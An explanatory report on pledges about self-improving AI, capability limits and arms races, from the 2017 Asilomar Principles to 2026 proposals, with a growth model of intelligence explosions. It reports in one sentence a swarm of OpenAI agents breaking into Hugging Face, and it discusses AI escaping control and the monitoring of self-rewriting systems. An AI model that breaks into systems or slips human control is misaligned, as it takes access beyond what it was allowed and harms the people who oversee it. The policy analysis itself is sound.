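# Commitments on self-improving AI, capability limits and arms races, from the Asilomar Principles to the pledges of 2026

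## What the commitments cover and what a commitment consists of

Since 2017, researchers, AI companies and governments have published promises about how they will develop artificial intelligence and what they will not do. Many of these promises concern AI that helps build better AI, and so might speed up its own development until people can no longer follow it. Others concern how capable AI systems should become and how quickly. Still others concern competition between companies or states that rewards whoever spends the least time on safety.

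An early and widely signed example is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements that grew out of a conference in California. More detailed promises followed from 2023, and in 2026 the subject reached heads of government. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that pursue a goal and act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts the break-in among the reasons calls for a slowdown found an audience in September. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham,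 warned a parliamentary committee that AI could escape human control.

### Three degrees of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Published definitions include this loop but differ on how much human help it may involve. NDTV, in a syndicated explainer, allows "little to no help from humans". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote to Burnham about self-improvement without human involvement, a prospect that "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Depending on the definition, a company that promises to act when recursive self-improvement begins may have to act now or not for years.

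At the low end, people do the research and AI is one of their tools. NDTV reports that, according to Anthropic, its coding program Claude Code writes most of the code in many internal projects, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The figure comes from the company that sells the tool, and the amount of code is a poor measure of scientific progress. Still, this use of AI already meets the loose definition, because current models help build later ones.

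In the middle case, AI does most of the research while people choose the questions and judge the answers. OpenAI places itself near this case. Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Taken literally, this means the agents account for three-quarters of the working days, but a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a scientist's. NDTV mentions a Princeton-led study in which leading agents managed engineering tasks but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas, so the agents' three days may go mostly to the easier part of the job. AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do. Because it is a matter of degree, a company can move gradually from the first case to the second, with no single day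 marking the change.

In full recursive self-improvement, an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. AI cannot yet do this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). NDTV reports that some AI executives put self-improvement three to five years away. Woollacott (2026) is referring to full self-improvement when she writes of humans dropping out of the loop in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Much of the alarm is about this case, but the available measurements describe the two lesser ones.

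### Limits on AI, and beliefs about its limits

The phrase "capability limit" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One of the Asilomar principles advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. This is advice about what to believe, so training a more powerful model can't violate it. *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay by Altman and Brockman, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which are levels of capability that developers would agree not to pass until they had met a stated safety condition. The two meanings are related, since anyone certain that AI will level off near human ability would see little need for an agreed limit.

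A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards or a halt. The developer may continue once the safeguards are in place. If the required safeguards are hard enough to build, a threshold works as a limit in practice. OpenAI's proposal combines a threshold with a limit.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development or setting a limit on capability. Amodei argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The "frontier" is the highest general capability that any model has reached so far, and a frontier model is one at or near it.

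### Two kinds of race

The Asilomar list has one principle against cutting corners on safety, which concerns companies in a commercial race to create AI, and another against an arms race, meaning military competition between states. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017) explains that the arms race principle is specifically about lethal autonomous weapons.

Martin describes the commercial race as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would accept restraint if it could be sure the other would too, but presses on without that assurance. He says Anthropic and OpenAI each fear that the other would take advantage of a slowdown. On the military side, President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human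 control of military SI*.

The race between states and the race between companies affect each other. The Trump administration has resisted calls for a slowdown partly because a pause might let China catch up, which makes rivalry between states a reason for companies to keep going. But a promise about one race doesn't cover the other. Two governments could keep humans in charge of every weapon while their companies skimped on safety tests, and a company that tested carefully could still sell to an army.

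### The documents and whom they bind

A statement of principles binds only the people who sign it, and only morally. According to the Asilomar page, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others signed the principles, but their signatures did not commit their employers. California legislators later copied the principles into a resolution (text on LegiScan), but such a resolution expresses an opinion and imposes no duty on developers.

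Open letters are even further from promises, because their signatories make demands of other people. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A company that continued such training in April 2023 ignored a request but broke no promise of its own. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

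A charter states an organisation's purpose and how it intends to behave; OpenAI published one in 2018. A company safety framework is closer to a rulebook, with capability thresholds and safeguards for each. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In each case, the company writes and interprets the text it has to follow, and can change it.

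All of these are voluntary commitments in the broad sense of public promises that no law or contract enforces. People often use the term only for promises that several companies make together at a government's invitation. Seven companies made such promises at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen did at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 six technology companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company can also make a commitment alone. Anthropic did so that month when it promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's.

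Governments usually make commitments to one another through declarations, which carry political weight but are not enforced by any court. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised serious risks from frontier AI. Some agreements are weaker than declarations. The United States and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), which commits them only to talk. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions does not appear in any written statement from their meeting, so neither side has a text to hold the other to. Burnham's compact for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, is so far only an intention.

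A law binds every developer within its scope, whether or not the developer agrees to it. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California's SB 53, of 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. A company may therefore keep a legal compliance document separate from its own policy, as Anthropic did when it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to show that a developer will write one document to satisfy the law and follow another "for real". That is a hostile reading, since the two documents may simply serve different purposes. But the separation does mean that regulators cannot necessarily enforce a strict commitment in a company's own policy.

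Proposals are separate from promises, though news reports easily blur the two. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic itself has promised to wait 14 days.

| Date | Document | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles | Principles | Safe and beneficial AI, including self-improvement and races |
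| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | Charter | OpenAI's conduct as AI nears human ability |
| March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Open letter | Six-month halt to the largest training runs |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitment | Safety testing, security and disclosure |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first version | Company safety framework | Safeguards tied to capability |
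| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Declaration | Risks from frontier AI |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version | Company safety framework | Safeguards tied to capability |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Company safety framework | Safeguards tied to capability |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary commitment | Thresholds for severe risks |
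| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Law | Duties on AI developers and users |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Law | Published safety frameworks |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Open letter | Conditional prohibition of superintelligence |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first pacing essay | Proposal and company promise | Slower progress; embedded evaluators |
| September 2026 | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Agreement to talk | AI risks between the two states |
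| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | Internal controls and outside audit |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi understanding | Spoken agreement | Humans in military decisions |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second pacing essay | Proposal and company promises | Legislation; waiting period |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's essay on human control | Proposal | Shared capability limits |
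| November 2026 | Burnham's principles for the G20 | Proposal | Control, transparency, verification, benefits |

### The six parts of a commitment

A promise in any kind of document must specify six things before anyone can tell whether its maker kept it: who is making it, what triggers it, what must then be done, what exceptions apply, who verifies compliance, and what happens after a breach. Suppose an invented company, Calder, publishes the following policy.

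> If a Calder model can complete, without human help, half of the research tasks our staff completed last year, we will stop training more capable models until our security meets a published standard. We may continue if a competitor has already released an equally capable model. An outside assessor will review each decision, and we will announce any departure from this policy within 30 days.

Only Calder has made the promise. A firm that licenses Calder's models, or buys the company, has promised nothing unless it makes the promise too. Real texts can be less clear about who is promising. Altman and Brockman, for example, write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and then describe this as a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make.

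The trigger is the score of one half. That score depends on which tasks are chosen and what counts as help, so if Calder decides both, it has some control over when its own promise starts to bind. A trigger set at full recursive self-improvement would have a worse problem, because the company might stay outside it by having one engineer approve each step.

Once the trigger is met, Calder must stop training more capable models until security reaches the published standard. In the meantime, it may keep selling its current model and even let that model do research.

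The next part of a commitment is the exception. A competitor exception, for example, lets a developer relax a promise because of what a rival has done or might do. The prisoner's dilemma explains why a company would want one, but if every company adopts the same clause, the first to go ahead releases all the others from their promises. Other exceptions depend on the purpose of the work. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as work on capabilities.

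Verification depends on what the assessor can see. If Calder supplies the test scores and the assessor only reads them, the outside check adds little. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic's announcement that it had moved the start of a training run from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. The blogger still believes that something moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk applies to what Anthropic said it had done and does not oblige the company to delay anything again.

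If Calder breaches its commitment, it is only required to announce this publicly. Embarrassment may be a real penalty for a company that relies on its reputation to attract staff and customers, though it is hard to measure. A legislature could add fines.

Many texts omit some of these parts. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which draws on Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Without a defined limit, no laboratory could break the commitment as it stands.

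### Kept, broken, withdrawn or untested

Calder promised that if a model passes the one-half mark, the company will stop training until its security meets the standard, unless an exception applies.

Calder might also delete the policy, raise the mark from one half to nine-tenths, or add the competitor exception a year after publishing the rest. These changes withdraw or weaken the promise. Critics are likely to call this a breach too, with some justification if the change comes a week before the model reaches the mark, so the dates of successive versions matter. But unlike a company that breaks a standing promise, one that amends its policy in public has at least told people what they can no longer rely on.

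A promise is untested if its trigger has not occurred, or if its wording is too vague to tell whether the trigger has occurred. Some conditions make a test unlikely from the start. For example, Tech Trenches describes an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same, as one "that never has to be kept".

Calder's promise contained an awkward exception from the beginning. If a rival releases an equally capable model, Calder can continue a training run that the promise seemed to rule out and still keep the promise as written.

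## What the early AI principles said, 2017 to 2019

None of the Asilomar AI Principles is as exact as Calder's one-half mark. The drafters wanted to find out what AI researchers could agree on, and much of the principles' vagueness comes from how they did this.

### How the Asilomar list came about

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers attended. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) describes it as the sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. GeekWire pointed out that scientists had also met at Asilomar in 1975, to define the limits of biotechnology.

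The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. Staff read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled the views they found on how to manage it, and condensed these into a draft. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The staff then polled all the participants on every version. At least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

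A threshold that high favours statements to which almost nobody objects, because eleven dissenters in a room of 100 could block one. In *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), one of a series that Ariel Conn conducted for the Institute, the Cornell computer scientist recalled that when people discussed the drafts over lunch, the usual response was "well of course this sounds good".

The conference followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so outsiders can't tell who argued for which words. Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017) quotes principle 9 as giving the designers of advanced AI "the obligation and responsibility" to shape its moral implications, while the adopted text reads "a responsibility and opportunity". If Conn was reading from a draft, the word "obligation" was removed before the principles were adopted.

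More than 800 people had signed the principles by the end of January, according to GeekWire. The count later reached 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, though the Institute's page still shows an older, much lower count. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names several signatories who had or later gained power over AI companies. Demis Hassabis already ran Google DeepMind. Elon Musk, who had given the Institute $10 million in 2015, later founded xAI, and Tasha McCauley later sat on OpenAI's board. Research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI also endorsed the principles. Critics can therefore hold some of the industry's leaders personally to the principles they signed.

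### Six principles, word by word

Six of the 23 Asilomar Principles concern racing, capability, large risks or self-improvement. None of them contains an exception, names anyone to verify compliance or sets a consequence for a breach, so each lacks three of the six parts of a commitment.

| Principle | Who must act | Trigger | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | Teams developing AI | None; it always applies | Cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety standards |
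| 18, AI Arms Race | Nobody named | None; it always applies | Avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| 19, Capability Caution | "We" | Lack of consensus | Make no strong assumptions about upper limits |
| 20, Importance | Nobody named | The prospect of advanced AI | Plan for it with matching care and resources |
| 21, Risks | Nobody named | Any risk from an AI system | Plan and mitigate in proportion to expected impact |
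| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Nobody named | A system designed to improve or copy itself, with rapid growth possible | Apply strict safety and control measures |

Nearly all 23 Asilomar Principles use "should". Only three use the stronger "must", including the ones on risks and on self-improvement.

Principle 5 of the Asilomar Principles, titled "Race Avoidance," reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't forbid racing. Two companies could race as fast as they could and still comply, provided they had agreed on safety tests and both ran them. A careful company that refused to talk to its rivals would not comply, because the duty is to cooperate.

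Conn collected views on this principle in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017). She quotes Musk's warning that if a competitor races towards AI and you don't, "they will crush you". Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told her that cutting corners on safety is selfish and makes sense only to someone who expects to get most of the benefit. An appeal to conscience might work if Greene is right, but if Musk is right, a company that heeds it will go out of business. Greene also leaves out developers who race because they expect somebody more careless to get there first and believe they are serving the public good.

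Susan Craw, a professor of AI, strongly supported the principle but could see no way to police it "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought cooperation would need a professional culture that AI lacks. He says in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) that architects and doctors need licences and training, whereas anyone who can write code is in effect a programmer, so a code of ethics would have no clearly defined profession to bind.

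Principle 18 is the shortest of the six: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Although it is titled AI Arms Race, it doesn't cover software for cyberattacks, surveillance systems or AI that advises generals. Some of the people Conn interviewed had wider fears. Susan Schneider, a philosopher, worried about the strategic use of superintelligent AI in war, even where no autonomous weapon is involved.

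The principle also opposes only the race, not the weapons. A 2015 open letter had called for a ban on the weapons, and it had more than 20,000 signatures according to Conn's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017). Toby Walsh, the AI professor who led the letter, worried that armies would field "stupid AI" that could not yet tell soldiers from civilians.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list but told Conn that principle 18 "doesn't seem to have any operational form". He pointed out that a race takes two sides, and that each will say it is merely making its own weapons more accurate and that the other should relax. Selman distinguished whether a race should be avoided from whether it can be, and thought the principle's main value was in getting countries to discuss the matter, as they had with atomic and biological weapons. That is a reasonable hope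 for a principle that doesn't specify who should act, but in expressing it Selman concedes Weld's point.

Principle 19 begins "There being no consensus" and advises that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is advice about what to believe and sets no cap on AI, though the wording could be misread that way. The advice would lapse if researchers reached a consensus.

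Conn's *How Smart Can AI Get?* (2017) shows that the signatories had very different reasons for agreeing with principle 19. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He reasoned that people who prepare for maximally capable AI lose little if they turn out to be wrong. Guruduth Banavar of IBM agreed with the principle because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", which is an argument against capping AI capabilities. Weld agreed with the wording but disliked the implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI than about a system that decided to kill people by itself.

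Conn's interpretation, that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits on AI capabilities, goes further than the text. Selman's is closer to the text because he thought it was a mistake to assume either that machines will reach superhuman ability or that something will stop them.

Under principle 20, advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", because it could profoundly change the history of life on Earth. Walsh, in Conn's *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (2017), replied that the same would have been true of the steam engine, the internet and fire, and that people had failed to plan well for the internet and fire. Under principle 21, risks from AI, especially catastrophic ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

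Lin asked whether "commensurate" in Principle 21 refers to the probability of a disaster, the damage, or the two multiplied together. "Expected impact" suggests the product, but he feared that very large numbers would then overwhelm the calculation, and gave the example of a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 per cent, or one in 100 million. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths would be 75, which is too small to overwhelm the calculation. The figure becomes enormous only if it also includes all the people who would never be born. Principle 21 doesn't specify whether to count them, so two readers could arrive at budgets that differ by a factor of millions.

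Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the control of advanced AI, had a different complaint. In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), he called the principle "too vague" and argued that attention should depend on how much good it can do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more work than a larger one they can't. He offered a version with "more teeth", which states that mishandled human-level AI poses enormous accident risks and calls for enough trust among researchers that nobody feels pressure to rush. His version gives a better reason for caution but would be no easier to enforce.

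Principle 22 comes closest to the modern commitments. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate in a manner that could ...". Because of the word "could", the principle applies even if nobody has shown that rapid growth will happen. It allows self-improvement as long as those measures are in place.

The phrase "designed to" is a problem because an AI system can contribute to recursive self-improvement without anyone having designed it for that purpose. A company that sells a coding assistant to programmers, and also uses it to write the code for its next model, can say that it designed a tool for writing software. OpenAI would find this defence harder to use, because in 2026 it set out its progress towards recursive self-improvement. The principle also applies its safeguards to a system, whereas AI R&D automation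 is a process involving people and many models.

The reasons for principle 22 are hard to find. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists articles on arms races, capability, privacy and inequality, but none on self-improvement. Conn's interviews with Lin, Schneider, Selman and Yampolskiy did not cover principle 22 either, though Schneider came close when she discussed a more general principle on safety. She said that a superintelligent system can keep rewriting its own code, and that she did not see how anyone could verify that it was trustworthy. If so, inspecting the original program would reveal little about later versions, and the "control measures" in principle 22 would have to keep working after the code was rewritten.

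In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2019), the researcher Ramana Kumar said there was "still quite a lot of conceptual confusion" about the problem of self-improvement. The 2017 signatories had endorsed strict measures before anyone knew what those measures would be. GeekWire's reporter thought the last two principles, on self-improvement and superintelligence, sounded like science-fiction plots.

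### The case against signing

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) explained why he would not sign the principles. He had written on AI safety and taken part in the Puerto Rico meeting, but was not invited to Asilomar. He objected mainly that the principles demanded openness only about the causes of harm and about decisions in court. He wanted the makers of every advanced AI system to tell the public what it was for and how it worked. Otherwise people would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities fairly. He saw a warning about respectable companies in Volkswagen's recent use of secret software to hide its cheating on emissions.

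Hibbard expected critics to reply that openness would help malicious developers. He answered that those developers would lack data more than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret AI projects by their heavy use of processors, network bandwidth and electricity. Such detection would have supplied the verification that all six principles lack. Hibbard overlooked principle 4, which calls for transparency, but his complaint on behalf of the public holds because that principle covers only transparency among researchers and developers. GeekWire overstated the transparency required when it opened its report with a requirement that human authorities be able to audit how an AI platform works, since that principle applies only to judicial decisions.

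Hibbard also thought principle 18 was too narrow. He expected AI races in business and politics to do great harm, through extreme inequality and through machines that manipulate opinion. The list contains no principle against either kind of race as such.

Even supporters of the principles doubted that goodwill would be enough. Schneider did not have "the slightest idea" how to implement them, particularly in uncooperative countries. Lin signed because he saw the list as a "meta-analysis" that consolidated earlier sets of principles, and he considered norms much better than nothing. But he expected people to be "in for a rough ride" if norms were the main line of defence.

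Walsh gave the usual defence of the principles: "Of course, it's just a start." Yampolskiy, in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), likewise treated them as a list of unfinished technical work, and valued them for showing that leaders in the field took the issues seriously. This was a fair answer to the charge of vagueness in 2017, when researchers could not yet say what a control measure was. But the list never developed further. When California legislators reproduced it in 2023, all 23 principles had the same wording as on the Institute's page, and more exact triggers and safeguards had to come from other documents.

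### Beijing and the OECD in 2019

In 2018, companies began to publish their own principles, including OpenAI's Charter and Google's pledge on weapons. Two broader statements followed in May 2019, within days of each other.

On 25 May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the league's companies. The Beijing principles therefore had more institutional support than the Asilomar Principles, which individuals signed for themselves.

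The Beijing AI Principles address racing through governance, inviting cooperation across sectors and countries "to avoid malicious AI race", according to Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*. Asilomar's Principle 5 is narrower but more practical, because it specifies that development teams should cooperate on safety standards. The word "malicious" also lets any competitor exempt itself from the Beijing text, since none considers its own motives malicious.

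In its clause on the distant future, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) names superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. It encourages continuous research into their risks and recommends considering "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. The clause covers a similar subject to Asilomar's principle 21 but is weaker, because a developer can consider a design and then reject it. It does not mention self-improvement.

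Principles against racing can work only if the rivals know about them. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) observed that many Chinese researchers knew the English-language statements on AI ethics, but few people outside China knew of those by Tencent and Baidu.

Three days before the Beijing release, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issued its own Principles on AI, which its member governments endorsed. Its five principles for those who develop and use AI concern inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. None of them deals specifically with self-improvement, which Asilomar's principle 22 had singled out as a danger two years earlier. The robustness principle requires AI systems to be safe throughout their life cycle, which would cover a system that rewrites itself, but only as it covers any other AI system.

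### California's resolutions

The California State Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the Asilomar Principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for public policy on it. Kevin Kiley, a member of the state Assembly, introduced the resolution in April 2018 because, he told Techwire, he expected AI to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". The Assembly passed it in June and the Senate in August, unanimously.

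A second resolution, ACR 96, followed in 2023. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls it virtually identical to the first and describes the principles as being "as relevant now as they were" in 2017. The Assembly adopted the resolution 74 to 0 and sent it to the Senate. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) records a referral to the Senate judiciary committee but no Senate vote.

ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces the operative part of the second resolution, in which the legislature declares its support for the principles and the chief clerk sends out copies. The resolutions did not legally require developers to follow principle 22, even in California. The lopsided votes are weak evidence of conviction, because legislators have no reason to vote against a measure that burdens nobody.

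### Which principles could anyone be shown to have broken?

Principle 20 is almost impossible to violate because it combines a forecast with advice to take care. A developer would clearly violate Principle 21 only if it announced that its work might cause a catastrophe and made no plans at all. If it has any plan, however thin, whether it complies depends on what "commensurate" means.

Principle 18 can fail to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons even if no one breaks it. Historians might one day agree that such a race took place and still be unable to assign blame, for the reason Weld gave.

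Violations of Principle 19 are the easiest to spot, since a scientist who declares in print, without argument, that machines will never surpass people has clearly made a strong assumption. But a bad opinion like this endangers people only if someone relies on it.

A breach of principle 5 would be more serious and harder to prove. The best evidence would be internal messages showing that a team had refused to agree with its rivals on a safety test and then skipped the test to launch first. Outsiders seldom see such messages, and the Asilomar list gives them no right of access.

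A dangerous breach would be clearest under Principle 22. If a developer announced that it had built a system to improve itself rapidly, and ran it with no safeguards, it could not use the words "designed to" or "strict" to claim that it had complied. A developer with even a few safeguards could still argue that they were strict enough.

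## Why self-improvement and racing were thought dangerous

The Asilomar signatories asked for strict controls on self-improving AI but published almost nothing about why. The usual reason was already half a century old and came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

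Irving John Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is easy to miss because organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the passage before it, though a longer extract on Bookmate includes it. If the machine isn't docile, people have to control something cleverer than themselves, and faster progress gives them less time to learn how. Similarly, Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that under full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems can build their own successors, the methods for securing and monitoring them matter much more.

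The weak point in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that it need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if research has to wait for something other than intelligence. Each machine might design a better successor but take longer to do so than the machine before it.

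### A simple growth model

A simple equation shows what the disagreement is about. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how efficiently it turns computing power into capability, and let R be all the research done on it so far. Suppose that A = R^r, where r is the return to research, and that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

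To double A, the researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r). But their software is now twice as good, so they work twice as fast as they did at the same stage of the previous doubling. Dividing 2^(1/r) by 2 gives the formula.

If r is 1.25, total research has to grow by a factor of 1.74 to double A. Researchers who work twice as fast finish this in 0.87 times as long as the previous doubling took. If r is 0.8, research has to grow by a factor of 2.38, which more than offsets the doubled speed, so each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

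| r | Growth in R needed to double A | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 | 24.6 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 1.74 times | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. When r is 1.25, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that an infinite number of them would fit into 7.7 years. No real technology improves without end, so the equation must stop describing AI before then. But it might stop only after AI had become far more capable than people.

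Acceleration is much slower when r is just above 1. At 1.02, each doubling is still shorter than the last, but the infinite series of doublings takes 74 years. People living through the early part of it might see only steady progress.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation treats thinking as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A million AI researchers who shared the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

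The supply of chips is growing, though. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. More capable AI can also earn the money to buy more chips, which creates a second feedback loop through the economy.

Experiments need time as well as chips. In the equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but in practice a developer has to train a new model before it can help. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time. He shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that happening, a possibility Ord thinks recent economic models have neglected. The difference between the two kinds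 of growth might not matter to a government trying to keep up.

Partial automation may be the largest omission. If people still do a tenth of the work, and the rest has to wait for them, research can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does its share instantly. A similar limit applies to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that runs two processes, of which AI can improve only the first. If both use the same amount of computing power at the start, reducing the first one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI improves the parts it is good at improving until the remaining parts limit further progress.

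### Estimates of the feedback

Tom Cunningham, the lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, works at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note published by METR (2026), he and a colleague say they want to know whether to expect capabilities to accelerate. Their group estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the figures it uses, efficiency triples each year, and research staff and chips grow at roughly the same rate. That puts r at about 1, on the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

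This estimate could easily be wrong. The studies that Cunningham and colleagues list put the yearly improvement in software between 1.5 and 10 times. For the same growth in effort, that range implies an r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

AI does not yet do all the research, so r alone can't show whether progress now speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power.

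They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their figures, the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and 15 per cent a point would require about a ninefold gain.

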